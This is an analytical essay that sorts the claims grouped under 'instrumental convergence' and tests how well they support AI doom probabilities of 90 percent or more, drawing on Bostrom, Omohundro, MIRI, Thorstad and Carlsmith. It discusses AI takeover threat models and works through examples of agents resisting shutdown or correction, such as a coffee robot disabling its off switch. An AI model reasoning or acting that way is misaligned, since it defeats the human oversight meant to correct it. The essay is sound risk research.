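# Which instrumental convergence claim each step of high-confidence AI doom arguments relies on

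## The arguments and the objection to them

Instrumental convergence is a family of claims about goal-directed agents, human or artificial. The common idea is that an agent is usually more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, if it survives, keeps its options open and controls resources. Some writers on artificial intelligence use this idea to explain why a machine with no hostility toward people could still wipe them out. A few think this is close to certain. Their arguments are the high-confidence ones, which put the probability of catastrophe at about 90 percent or more, usually on the condition that developers build superintelligent AI with something like present methods.

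Critics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, answer that defenders of instrumental convergence have shown only that power is useful. The catastrophic conclusion requires that AI systems would actually pursue power, and pursue it far enough to end human control permanently. Whether this criticism applies to the high-confidence arguments depends on which instrumental convergence claim each of their steps relies on.

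### Goals, intelligence and misalignment

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else, as a person saving for a house deposit pursues money. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagined machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, compute digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. None of these machines places any final value on its own survival, but a paperclip maker can make more paperclips if it keeps running, so it has a reason to keep running. It also has a reason to guard its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if somebody reprogrammed it to make staples.

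Bostrom tried to keep this vocabulary from being misread. Stephen Omohundro, who wrote on the subject before him, had called such tendencies "drives", and Bostrom objected that the word suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, not because they have a drive to file them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and Nate Soares now heads, also uses "goal" without implying human-like desires. MIRI's *The Problem* calls a system goal-oriented if it keeps changing the world in ways that lead to one particular long-term outcome. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which doesn't hate anyone but captures pieces and narrows its opponent's options because those moves lead to wins.

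Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task. Soares told Persuasion that he meant AI better than the best human at every such task. MIRI includes economic and military capacities, and its lower bound is a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Stockfish beats every grandmaster but is far from superintelligent because it can only play chess. Lawfare pointed out that when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, they were worried about hypothetical systems, not existing ones.

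Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. It is meant to answer the objection that such a capable mind would see that paperclips are not worth killing for. The thesis depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, with no moral component. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about future pain in the usual way unless it will happen on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a twinge on any other day. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Bostrom allows for exceptions at the extremes. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent one that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

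The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online explainer, it claims only that somebody could in principle design a paperclip-making AI, and could also design a nice one. Bostrom adds in a footnote that nothing follows about how easy it would be in practice to give a superintelligence any chosen goal. The thesis would therefore still be true if 99% of the AIs developers made were kind. An argument that bad goals are likely has to be based on how developers actually make AI.

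A system is misaligned when it has goals its developers did not intend or would not want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reviews several definitions of misalignment, some about an agent's goals and some about its behavior, and notes that they are easy to meet. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count. The real cases Thorstad cites are small. One agent had a badly specified reward for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys but, when placed among many keys, collected them and ignored the chests, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

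The high-confidence arguments require much worse misalignment, in which a system gives human survival almost no weight. Thorstad doubts that the small cases grow into the large one, at least in language models, which have a good grasp of morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he called far from the best available, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It declined and gave sensible reasons. MIRI's position is that an AI can answer an ethics test the way its developers hope without having the values it expresses. MIRI is right on that narrow point, because a chat reply with nothing at stake is evidence of what a model understands but only weak evidence of what it would do with power. But discounting the reply only removes one reason to expect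 good values, without providing any reason to expect terrible ones.

### The shared skeleton

The high-confidence arguments differ in their details and have four steps in common:

1. Developers build systems far more capable than people.
2. The goals of those systems are not ours.
3. The systems take control.
4. Everyone dies.

*The Problem* is a useful example because MIRI gives separate reasons for each step. On capability, MIRI argues that nothing stops AI progress at the human level. Go programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest within a year. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, developers can expand a system by connecting more chips, and AI can help improve AI.

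MIRI argues that developers grow neural networks through training rather than designing them, and have no method for giving a system a particular goal or verifying that it has that goal. It compares this to evolution, in which natural selection favored reproductive success but gave humans a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to produce similar proxies for the intended goals, which track them for a while but diverge as the system becomes more capable.

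The takeover step requires an AI to have both a motive to take over and the ability to do so. The motive is that control over the future and over resources helps with nearly any goal, while people can get in the way. For the ability, MIRI compares a modern army with one from the eleventh century to argue that the side with far better technology wins.

Takeover does not require anyone's death, so the last step needs separate reasons. A system could find other uses for the air, water, sunlight and food that people live on, and for the matter in their bodies. People might also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would give the first a reason to remove them. Even a system with nothing to fear from humans could kill them by accident if its self-replicating machinery gave off enough heat and waste. MIRI thinks this could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

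Instrumental convergence matters most in the takeover step, where it supplies the motive, but the steps on either side also use it. The point about air and sunlight applies the same idea to things people need to live. And if a system has a reason to protect its goals, it has a reason to resist correction, so developers who get the goals wrong may have no chance to fix them. In the revised version of his list of "lethalities" on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky similarly traces the danger to orthogonality, the difficulty of alignment and instrumental convergence. His argument depends on the difficulty of alignment as much as on the other two, because if alignment were easy, developers could choose a good goal, and the usefulness of power would then make the system better at pursuing it.

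### Who gives which probability

The figures are easy to find and hard to compare, because the conditions attached to them differ.

Soares told The Times of London in the summer of 2025 that the probability of human extinction is "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to PanARMENIAN's *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025). Yudkowsky's prediction is above 99 percent, according to David Shariatmadari's Guardian article *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025). The book's thesis, which DT Next quoted in a profile of Yudkowsky, is conditional: if anyone builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding, everyone dies. When Persuasion asked Soares to explain the title, he made the milder claim that everybody's death is "the most likely outcome", which could mean a probability of 60 percent or 99 percent.

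MIRI's institutional estimate, given by its research leadership in *The problem* (2025), is an "upward of 90%" chance of extinction without an aggressive near-term policy response. The text went up on MIRI's website in February 2025 and on the forum LessWrong that August, according to its bibliographic entry. Because the condition concerns policy, the estimate already accounts for the chance that no one builds superintelligence. That makes it a stronger claim than the same percentage conditional on superintelligence being built.

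Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives the highest estimate, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reports as 99.99 percent. *AI Risk Expert* (January 2026), a summary of his interview with the podcaster Jack Neel, describes that figure as the probability of extinction after superintelligence is created.

Most prominent people who worry about AI give far lower odds than this. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within the next decade were over 10 percent, and people treated even that as shocking. The same coverage puts Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, at 10 to 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at up to 25 percent. In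 a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Shariatmadari cites, the median answer for extremely bad outcomes such as extinction was 5 percent, or 9 percent among those who had thought about the question a lot.

Some of this gap comes from people answering different questions. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 95 percent if superintelligence is built, and the chance that anyone builds it this century at 50 percent, has an overall figure of about 48 percent. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years and isn't conditional on superintelligence. "Doom" also means extinction to some people and a loss of human control to others. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such probabilities is making a wild guess, which is a fair criticism of his own range as well as Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent. But these differences don't explain the whole gap. Yudkowsky and Soares think almost nothing could save us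 once someone builds superintelligence with present methods, and such a strong claim requires every step of the argument to be very likely.

### Thorstad's objection

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom holds that certain things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals, and that this implies many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad denies that this follows, because agents have several goals at once and will not sacrifice all the others for one. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Showing that AI systems will seek some power would not be enough either. Thorstad seeks power in hoping for a monthly salary, and this threatens nobody. The argument for catastrophe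 requires a wide range of agents to seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He examines a leading informal argument for this claim and a leading mathematical one, and concludes that neither establishes it. He does not claim to have shown that catastrophe is unlikely.

In his June 2026 paper, Thorstad attacks an argument that he takes, with light editing, from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith's own estimates of the risk were far lower than those of the high-confidence writers. The bibliography doesn't include Yudkowsky, and it lists Soares only as co-author of a 2015 paper on formalizing convergent instrumental goals, which Thorstad leaves to a longer version of his own paper. Because Thorstad doesn't address Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, his verdict on Carlsmith's doesn't automatically apply to theirs.

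Thorstad's objection might apply with more force to the high-confidence arguments, since support too weak for Carlsmith's modest probability ought to be much too weak for 95 percent. But those arguments may also rest on a claim about the machine's values. Thorstad values things besides money, which keeps him from robbing the bank. The superintelligence in *The Problem* has no such values to restrain it by the time the question of takeover arises, because MIRI has already argued, in the step about goals, that training will fail to instill them. As an objection to MIRI's argument, then, the bank example is less relevant to whether an indifferent machine would take over than to whether developers would end up with one.

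Settling the matter requires separating the different claims called instrumental convergence, since proving one does not prove another. The next step is to calculate how strong a claim must be to support a conclusion with 90 or 99 percent confidence. It then makes sense to identify the claim each step uses in the two leading texts, Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" and his book with Soares, and to test the support for those claims against the theorems, decision theory and the observed behavior of AI systems.

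## Telling apart the claims called instrumental convergence

Writers use the name "instrumental convergence" for at least four claims. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. The usefulness claim: power would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
2. The best-plan claim: for most goals, the best plan available to the agent includes gaining power.
3. The pursuit claim: a wide range of intelligent agents would in fact be likely to seek power.
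4. The catastrophic pursuit claim: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

"Power" is shorthand here for the means these writers discuss, such as survival, resources, better technology and protection against having one's goals changed. The claims are ranked by how much a person has to show to establish each one, and a claim doesn't always imply the less demanding ones. Proving the catastrophic pursuit claim would also prove the pursuit claim. But the pursuit claim could be true while the best-plan claim was false, because an agent could seek power out of something like habit, because its training rewarded power, even where a better plan was available.

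### Omohundro's drives

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008), the earliest of the standard statements, predicted that certain drives "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". It defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". This is a strong pursuit claim about nearly every advanced system, with an exception for systems whose designers take precautions.

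Omohundro's usual example is a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, he warned that without careful design such a robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He gave two reasons for expecting AI systems to want resources. The first is the usefulness claim, that more space, time, matter and energy help with almost all goals. The second is that a system doesn't care by default whom it hurts in getting them. The prediction that the robot would steal relies heavily on the second reason, since a robot that did care might want the resources and still leave them alone.

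Omohundro also had an argument for why a system would act on what is useful. It relies on the economic idea of a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. An agent maximizes expected utility if it picks the action with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. Omohundro appealed to a theorem that an agent who doesn't do this is open to exploitation. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You could travel in circles forever, using up time and energy on every leg, without ending up anywhere you like better. He expected that a system able to rewrite itself would look for and remove such weaknesses until it closely resembled a perfect maximizer.

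In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) reasoned that the chess robot would give a very low score to a future in which it is unplugged, because it would win no more games. If a roboticist is going to keep trying to unplug it, stopping the roboticist for good scores higher. The robot becomes a killer because nothing in its utility function "gives a negative weight to murder". Omohundro proposed adding "prosocial terms" to the function and building laws and enforcement around such machines.

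The weak point is the step from being exploitable to becoming perfectly rational. Bostrom points out that an agent with incoherent probabilities loses little if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or if it refuses to bet. It might save effort by leaving the incoherence alone. Thorstad notes that many arguments that agents will pursue something because it is useful assume the agents optimize goals, often as expected-utility maximizers. He says this assumption may not be obvious, but sets the point aside to make a different objection.

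In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none when you are off, then you "should try to keep yourself from being turned off". He says his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with this logic, and he is puzzled when very smart people resist it. The logic is simple, but "should" here means that staying on serves the goal. Predicting that a real chess robot will resist being turned off requires further assumptions about how it plans and what else it values.

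### The inference in Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom's official statement of the thesis makes two claims in one sentence. The first is the usefulness claim, that attaining certain instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide variety of final goals and situations. From this he infers the pursuit claim, that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He joins the two with the word "implying", so a reader who accepts the first can easily accept the second without noticing the inference.

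The strength of the thesis also varies within Bostrom's paper. He writes in the abstract that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals". When he introduces the formal statement, he says that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to do so, but the formal statement itself covers only "many" agents. Someone who quotes the abstract therefore has to defend a stronger claim than the formal statement.

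In support of the inference, Bostrom says that more intelligent agents are more likely to notice what would help them. That addresses agents who miss the usefulness of power through ignorance, but not those who notice it and decide that pursuing power isn't worthwhile. Bostrom gives several examples of the latter. An agent with poor technology may gain too little from extra resources to justify acquiring them. One that arrives after its competitors have claimed everything may have nothing left to colonize. Even intelligence can stop being worth maintaining, as with the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain.

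Bostrom thinks these exceptions matter much less for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Once it can build self-replicating space probes, it can gain more resources with almost no effort, so even a small benefit is reason enough to acquire them. He concludes that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead such a system to seek unlimited resources. Near its end, the paper gives the example of a machine that calculates digits of pi and has a reason, in many situations, to remove potential threats to itself. It would destroy humanity if it expected to calculate more digits that way than by cooperating.

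This goes far beyond the formal thesis. Bostrom is now describing unlimited power rather than some power, and a superintelligence that nobody can oppose rather than intelligent agents in general. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* uses this stronger version, taking the thesis to be that a superintelligent AI is likely to pose an existential threat whatever it desires. Bostrom's text supports both readings, which is one reason people who argue about "the" instrumental convergence thesis talk past each other.

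### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad, like the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, splits Bostrom's sentence into two claims. Thorstad calls the first Goal Realization: several values "would increase the chances of an agent's final goal being realized" across a wide range of goals and situations. He calls the second Goal Pursuit: several values "would be likely to be pursued by a wide range of intelligent agents". He then adds a third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that agents would pursue those values so far that success would lead to humanity's "permanent and existentially catastrophic disempowerment". These are, in order, the usefulness claim, the pursuit claim and the catastrophic pursuit claim.

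Goal Realization is about what would help achieve goals, whereas Goal Pursuit is about what agents, who usually have many goals at once, will do. Thorstad illustrates the difference between all three claims with his own attitude to money. Money is useful to him and he works for his pay, but his other values keep him from robbing a bank. He admits to sometimes compromising those values, but not to abandoning them for a large gain. He makes a similar point about world domination, which most people don't seek, partly because they expect to fail and partly because it doesn't appeal to them.

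Later writers often define instrumental convergence as the usefulness claim alone. Thorstad quotes definitions by Adam Bales and colleagues, by Leonard Dung, and by Richard Ngo and Bales, all of which concern what is useful for achieving goals. This definition is fine, but it becomes a problem when a writer defends the thesis in that sense and later uses it to predict what AI systems will do.

### Yudkowsky's definition

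Thorstad's classification doesn't include a claim that Yudkowsky treats as the definition of instrumental convergence. That claim is stronger than a claim of usefulness, but it isn't a prediction about behavior.

The definition, in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, concerns policies, which are complete plans of action. Take all the policies open to an agent and divide them into two classes, for example those that involve acquiring more resources and those that don't. Call the first class X. Then X is a convergent instrumental strategy if, for "most compactly describable goals", the best policy is likely to fall in X. For an agent with utility function U, the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility:

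best(U) = argmax E[U | π], over all available policies π

The best-plan claim is that best(U) lies in X for most choices of U.

To make "most" less vague, Yudkowsky suggests writing utility functions as computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, in some simple programming language. He would exclude programs that take too long to run or that no realistic agent could plan with. A set of policies X then counts as convergent if the best policy an agent could find seems to be in X for at least 90 percent of the remaining programs. He calls the 90 percent threshold arbitrary and leaves the judgment to intuition, without calculating a share for any strategy. This threshold is a proportion of short programs and is unrelated to the 90 percent in high-confidence arguments, which is a probability of catastrophe.

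Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of possible strings, so if every string counts once, about half of them have the full 1,000 bits and 99.9 percent have more than 990. Before any filtering, then, the "compactly describable" goals are mostly the least compact ones allowed. Giving shorter programs more weight would change the collection and might change the share. An earlier version in the LessWrong revision history had "most goals" without "compactly describable". The narrower wording is better because "most" has no clear meaning for an unlimited collection of goals until someone specifies how to count them, but it still leaves open whether the goals of a large neural network trained on vast amounts of human writing would be compact in this sense.

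Yudkowsky says explicitly that a strategy can be useful without being convergent. Paying him $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco would get you there, which is better than staying at home, but someone else will sell you a ticket for $400. To show that a strategy is convergent, you have to believe that no strategy outside its class would do better for most goals. This is easier to believe of a broad class such as "acquire resources", which has few plausible competitors, than of a narrow one such as "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes", which has many.

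He applies the same standard to peaceful strategies. A machine that wants paperclips would get more of them by trading with people than by doing nothing, but trade is not its best plan if it could get still more by turning the people into paperclip-making machinery. He imagines an unopposed paperclip maker that could produce 10^55 paperclips by spreading as far as possible and using all the matter it reached. We should expect such a machine to get at least that many, whatever it does, so anyone who thinks it would live alongside us has to describe a peaceful plan that it would expect to yield more. A companion page, Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies*, accordingly lists preventing competitors and avoiding shutdown as plausible strategies, and keeping humans around for the knowledge in their DNA as an implausible one. These lists are informed guesses about the best plans, and they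 assume an agent efficient enough not to settle for a worse one.

Thorstad's bank example doesn't count against the best-plan claim. Yudkowsky's utility function covers everything the agent cares about, including other people if it cares about them. Because Thorstad cares about fairness, robbing a bank is not his best plan, even though the money would be useful. The example shows that we can't infer that he will rob a bank just because money would help him. We could still infer it if robbing the bank were his best plan, all things considered, provided that he is good at finding his best plan and acts on it.

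Yudkowsky and Thorstad agree more than one might expect on the remaining question of which goals an agent has. The convergence claim is about most goals, so it allows exceptions. If a particular oak tree is precious to you, you won't cut it down for wood, and Arbital's explanation adds that it doesn't matter whether cutting it down would serve most of the other utility functions you could have had. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips without superconductors won't use them, however good they are for everything else.

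An agent can also pursue resources without a separate drive to acquire them, just as airline passengers buy tickets only because they want to go somewhere. The agent is choosing the plan that best serves its goal, and it will stop acquiring resources when they no longer serve that goal. A paperclip maker, for example, wouldn't tear down a working paperclip factory for scrap. The agent also has to understand enough about itself to see how resources would help, since acquiring computing power looks useful only to a system that knows it runs on computers. Training might produce the same behavior without that understanding, if the system performed better whenever it got more computing power and training reinforced whatever had gotten it more. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that the machine learning of the time was well short of the abilities that would naturally lead to such strategies.

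Yudkowsky also denies that the best-plan claim forecasts what laboratories will build. The claim describes "the larger design space of possible agents" and does not by itself imply anything about whether developers will want to build an exception, try to, or succeed. One possible exception is a system that loses utility for having a large effect on the world and can finish its tasks with limited effort in a limited place. He argues that building such a system takes deliberate work and that, if the work fails, the result is likely to be an ordinary resource-seeking agent. The page ends with an unfinished note to its editors to explain that the proposition is "convergent pressure, not convergent decision". His definition of instrumental convergence therefore does not include the pursuit claim, and any argument that uses it to predict a takeover needs additional premises about the goals and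 abilities of real systems.

### What a claim counts, and how much of it

Each of the four claims is incomplete without a reference class and the share of that class it applies to. The reference class might be all possible goals, all the systems people are likely to build, or only misaligned systems able to win a conflict with humanity. The share might be many, most or nearly all.

Thorstad illustrates the problem with changing the reference class partway through an argument. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at -100. Someone with these values swapped would prefer robbery. He then adds the options of blackmailing her, at -150, and murdering her, at -500. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them, or 75 percent, give the highest value to a crime. Adding more crimes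 to the list would raise that share. But this doesn't show that Thorstad is likely to prefer crime, because his values come from his genes, upbringing and capacity for moral learning rather than a random choice among the possible assignments. Some of the power-seeking theorems rely on counts of this kind.

Shares of possible goals can still matter, though. If developers chose a utility function at random from Yudkowsky's collection, a 90 percent share would be a 90 percent probability. The more firmly training steers a system toward particular goals, the less we can infer from the original share. Firm steering could also make things worse, for example if companies rewarded systems for winning long competitions over money and influence. Yudkowsky and Thorstad therefore disagree mainly about training. Thorstad expects a capable system with a decent moral education to learn that it shouldn't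 disempower humanity. Yudkowsky expects attempts to build an exception to fail and to produce systems that resemble the majority.

The claim that a high share of AI systems would take over is easier to defend if it covers only misaligned systems able to succeed. But that class is still too broad if it includes mildly misaligned systems, since one that slightly overvalues green tea might have no interest in taking over. If the class includes only systems that give human survival almost no weight, then plausibly nearly all of them would take over if they could do so with little effort or risk. Anyone making the argument then has to show that developers will build such systems, which can't be inferred from how the systems would behave once built.

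The words these claims use for proportions also need careful reading. "Many" can describe a small minority, as when 50 systems out of 1,000 seek power. "A wide range" describes variety rather than a proportion, so a hundred very different goals could all favor power and still be a tiny fraction of the goals that AI systems have. Both Thorstad's and Bostrom's definitions have this weakness. Someone could establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit as Thorstad words it without showing that even half of all advanced systems would seek catastrophic power.

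### A robot that fetches coffee

A familiar example in this field is a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. Suppose it delivers the coffee 99 percent of the time if nobody interferes, and there is a 2 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its chance of success is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97 percent.

If the robot could disable its off switch without giving anything up, its chance of success would rise to 99 percent. The same would be true if it were fetching tea or delivering the mail. The usefulness claim is that control over the switch would help with a wide range of errands.

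Disabling the switch may still not be the robot's best plan. Suppose people would notice the tampering 5 percent of the time and stop the errand. The robot's chance of success if it tampered would be 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 percent, and it would do better to leave the switch alone. A much more capable robot, which people would catch only once in a thousand attempts, would succeed 98.9 percent of the time by tampering. If it cares only about the coffee, tampering is its better plan. The best-plan claim is the generalization that, for most goals, a sufficiently capable agent's best plan includes a step like this. "Most" allows for exceptions, such as a robot that would rather fail to bring the coffee than disobey its owner.

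The pursuit claim is about what coffee robots would actually do. A robot that follows a fixed route between the kitchen and the desk never considers its switch. One that plans ahead might consider it and still leave it alone, because its makers trained it to accept shutdown or because it has learned some respect for its owner's wishes. To predict that a wide range of robots would tamper with their switches, we have to know how people build them, and we can't learn that from the percentages.

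Disabling one switch is also much less than disempowering humanity. The catastrophic pursuit claim requires the robots to seek enough control that people could never interfere again. Tampering already gives them a 98.9 percent chance of success, so a takeover could add at most 1.1 percentage points. To add anything, it would have to be very reliable and finish while people still wanted the coffee.

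Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use extra resources to count them again and again, becoming slightly more confident each time. It would keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests as long as no other action scored higher. A coffee robot could keep verifying its delivery in the same way. This argument is correct for a pure maximizer that has no other concerns, if further checking has no relevant downside. It fails if the robot's goal also gives weight to leaving the world as it found it, and that matters more than the extra certainty. It also fails if the robot stops once the coffee is likely enough to have arrived. Whether a small goal leads to catastrophic pursuit of resources depends on these details, which "fetch the coffee" doesn't specify.

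### Classifying a sentence

To find out which claim a sentence makes, ask four questions:

1. Does it describe what would help, what would be best, or what an agent would do?
2. How much power is involved, and would gaining it permanently disempower humanity?
3. What does it count over: possible goals, systems people are likely to build, or misaligned systems able to win?
4. What share of them does it cover?

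The first question distinguishes the usefulness, best-plan and pursuit claims from one another, and the second distinguishes ordinary pursuit from catastrophic pursuit. The other two identify the reference class and the share. If one of these questions can't be answered from the sentence, the answer has to come from the surrounding argument.

| Source and wording | Claim | Reference class | Share |
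|---|---|---|---|
| Bales and colleagues, as Thorstad quotes them: certain subgoals are "useful for achieving a wide variety of final goals" | Usefulness | Final goals | Not stated |
| Arbital: the best policies for most compactly describable goals fall in one class | Best-plan | Utility functions written as short programs | Most, with 90% as the threshold |
| Omohundro: "AIs will want to acquire basic resources" | Pursuit | Sufficiently powerful AI systems | Almost all |
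| Bostrom: unlimited resource acquisition by a superintelligence without rivals | Catastrophic pursuit, if nothing restrains it | Possible final goals of such a system | "Extremely wide range", so not stated |

The most common mistake is to read "useful for" as "will seek". Words like "incentive", "reason" and "drive" encourage this mistake because people use them both for what would benefit an agent and for what motivates it. One way to tell the two claims apart is to add "but it won't seek power" to the sentence. "Power would help this system, but it won't seek power" is consistent, so the original sentence claimed only that power is useful. The addition makes no sense after "This system will probably seek power", because that sentence already predicts what the system will do.

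Critics can make the reverse mistake of treating one restrained agent as a refutation. A person who would never rob a bank, or a coffee robot that leaves its off switch alone, shows that agents don't always pursue what would be useful for their goals. The best-plan claim can still be true, because it allows for exceptions.

The other common mistake is to treat a share of possible goals as a share of the systems people build. Nearly all the ways of bolting a car's parts together produce something that won't drive, yet most cars leave the factory in working order. Because so few arrangements work, the factory has to be careful, but we have to look at the factory to know how many of its cars will drive.

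## How strong the claim must be for a given probability of catastrophe

An argument for catastrophe usually needs several things to happen. To find the probability that all of them happen, estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If three steps each have a probability of 80 percent, their combined probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. We can also work backward from the 95 percent that Soares gave The Times to calculate how probable the steps have to be, including those that depend on instrumental convergence.

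### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument that Thorstad criticizes is a useful example because Carlsmith (2021) assigned a probability to every step. His paper, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would let them do. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system doesn't have to be superintelligent, since it can be worse than people at many other things.

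Each premise is about what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. Feasibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
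4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion in total (65%).
5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization (95%).

The product of the probabilities for the six premises is 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith rounded to 5. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises. He warned readers not to put much weight on the number. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and optimistic or pessimistic values for the premises gave results from 1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, in a note that gives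 no new figures for the individual premises.

Unlike most of the high-confidence estimates, these include the chance that nobody builds such systems. Removing the feasibility and incentives premises from Carlsmith's 2021 calculation makes the comparison fairer and raises his result to about 10 percent. The probability would presumably be higher for superintelligence, which would be harder to contain than an APS system.

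### What certainty about power-seeking would add

Proving the power-seeking premise would raise its probability from 65 to 100 percent, and Carlsmith's product from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. The increase is small because he already thought the premise more likely than not, and the other five premises are as uncertain as before.

This understates how much the argument depends on instrumental convergence, because the alignment premise draws on it too. As Thorstad summarizes the connection, it is difficult to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid and is supposed to supply two towns, but whose faulty objective makes it supply only one during certain storms. That is harmful, but it doesn't threaten civilization. The fault becomes much more dangerous if the system hacks into other computers to plan the deliveries better,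 or resists engineers who try to disconnect it. If power is useful for most faulty objectives, many ordinary mistakes could turn into dangerous ones, so developers have to get the objective more nearly right.

If both premises were certain, the product would be 19.8 percent. If it were also certain that the systems are feasible and the incentives strong, the product would rise to 38 percent. It goes no higher because Carlsmith gave only a 40 percent chance that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the loss of all human power.

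Proving instrumental convergence, at least in the form Carlsmith gives it, would not on its own make the alignment premise certain. His version is a pursuit claim about systems that plan toward faulty objectives. By default, we should expect such a system to seek power in unintended ways in at least some physically possible situation. His alignment premise concerns the situations that deployed systems will actually meet. For example, an AI might be willing to seize power if it controlled an army, but never control one. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would behave well in every possible situation. He was much less sure about the situations that would actually arise, because developers can limit what a system can do and where they use it. He also thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

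A stronger convergence claim would affect more of the calculation. Carlsmith's power-seeking premise requires only that some systems seek enough power to do about as much damage as six Hurricane Katrinas. If we learned that most systems would seek total control (the catastrophic pursuit claim), we should also raise the probability of the disempowerment premise, by an amount that depends on whether they could succeed. If the alignment, power-seeking and disempowerment premises were all certain, and we took the systems and incentives as given, the probability of catastrophe would be 95 percent, which is Carlsmith's figure for the catastrophe premise, the only one still uncertain.

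### Soares's figures for the same premises

Soares reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and gave his own probabilities. He chose them quickly and rounded them to the nearest 5 percent, so his 100s mean "close to certain". The last column of the table shows his figure divided by Carlsmith's.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
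| Feasibility | 65% | 85% | 1.31 |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 95% | 1.46 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 2.38 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
| All six | 5.1% | 69% | 13.4 |

Carlsmith and Soares disagree most about alignment and about whether serious damage would grow into complete disempowerment. If Carlsmith replaced only his power-seeking figure with Soares's, his total would rise to 7.5 percent. If he instead replaced only his figures for alignment and disempowerment, it would rise to 27 percent.

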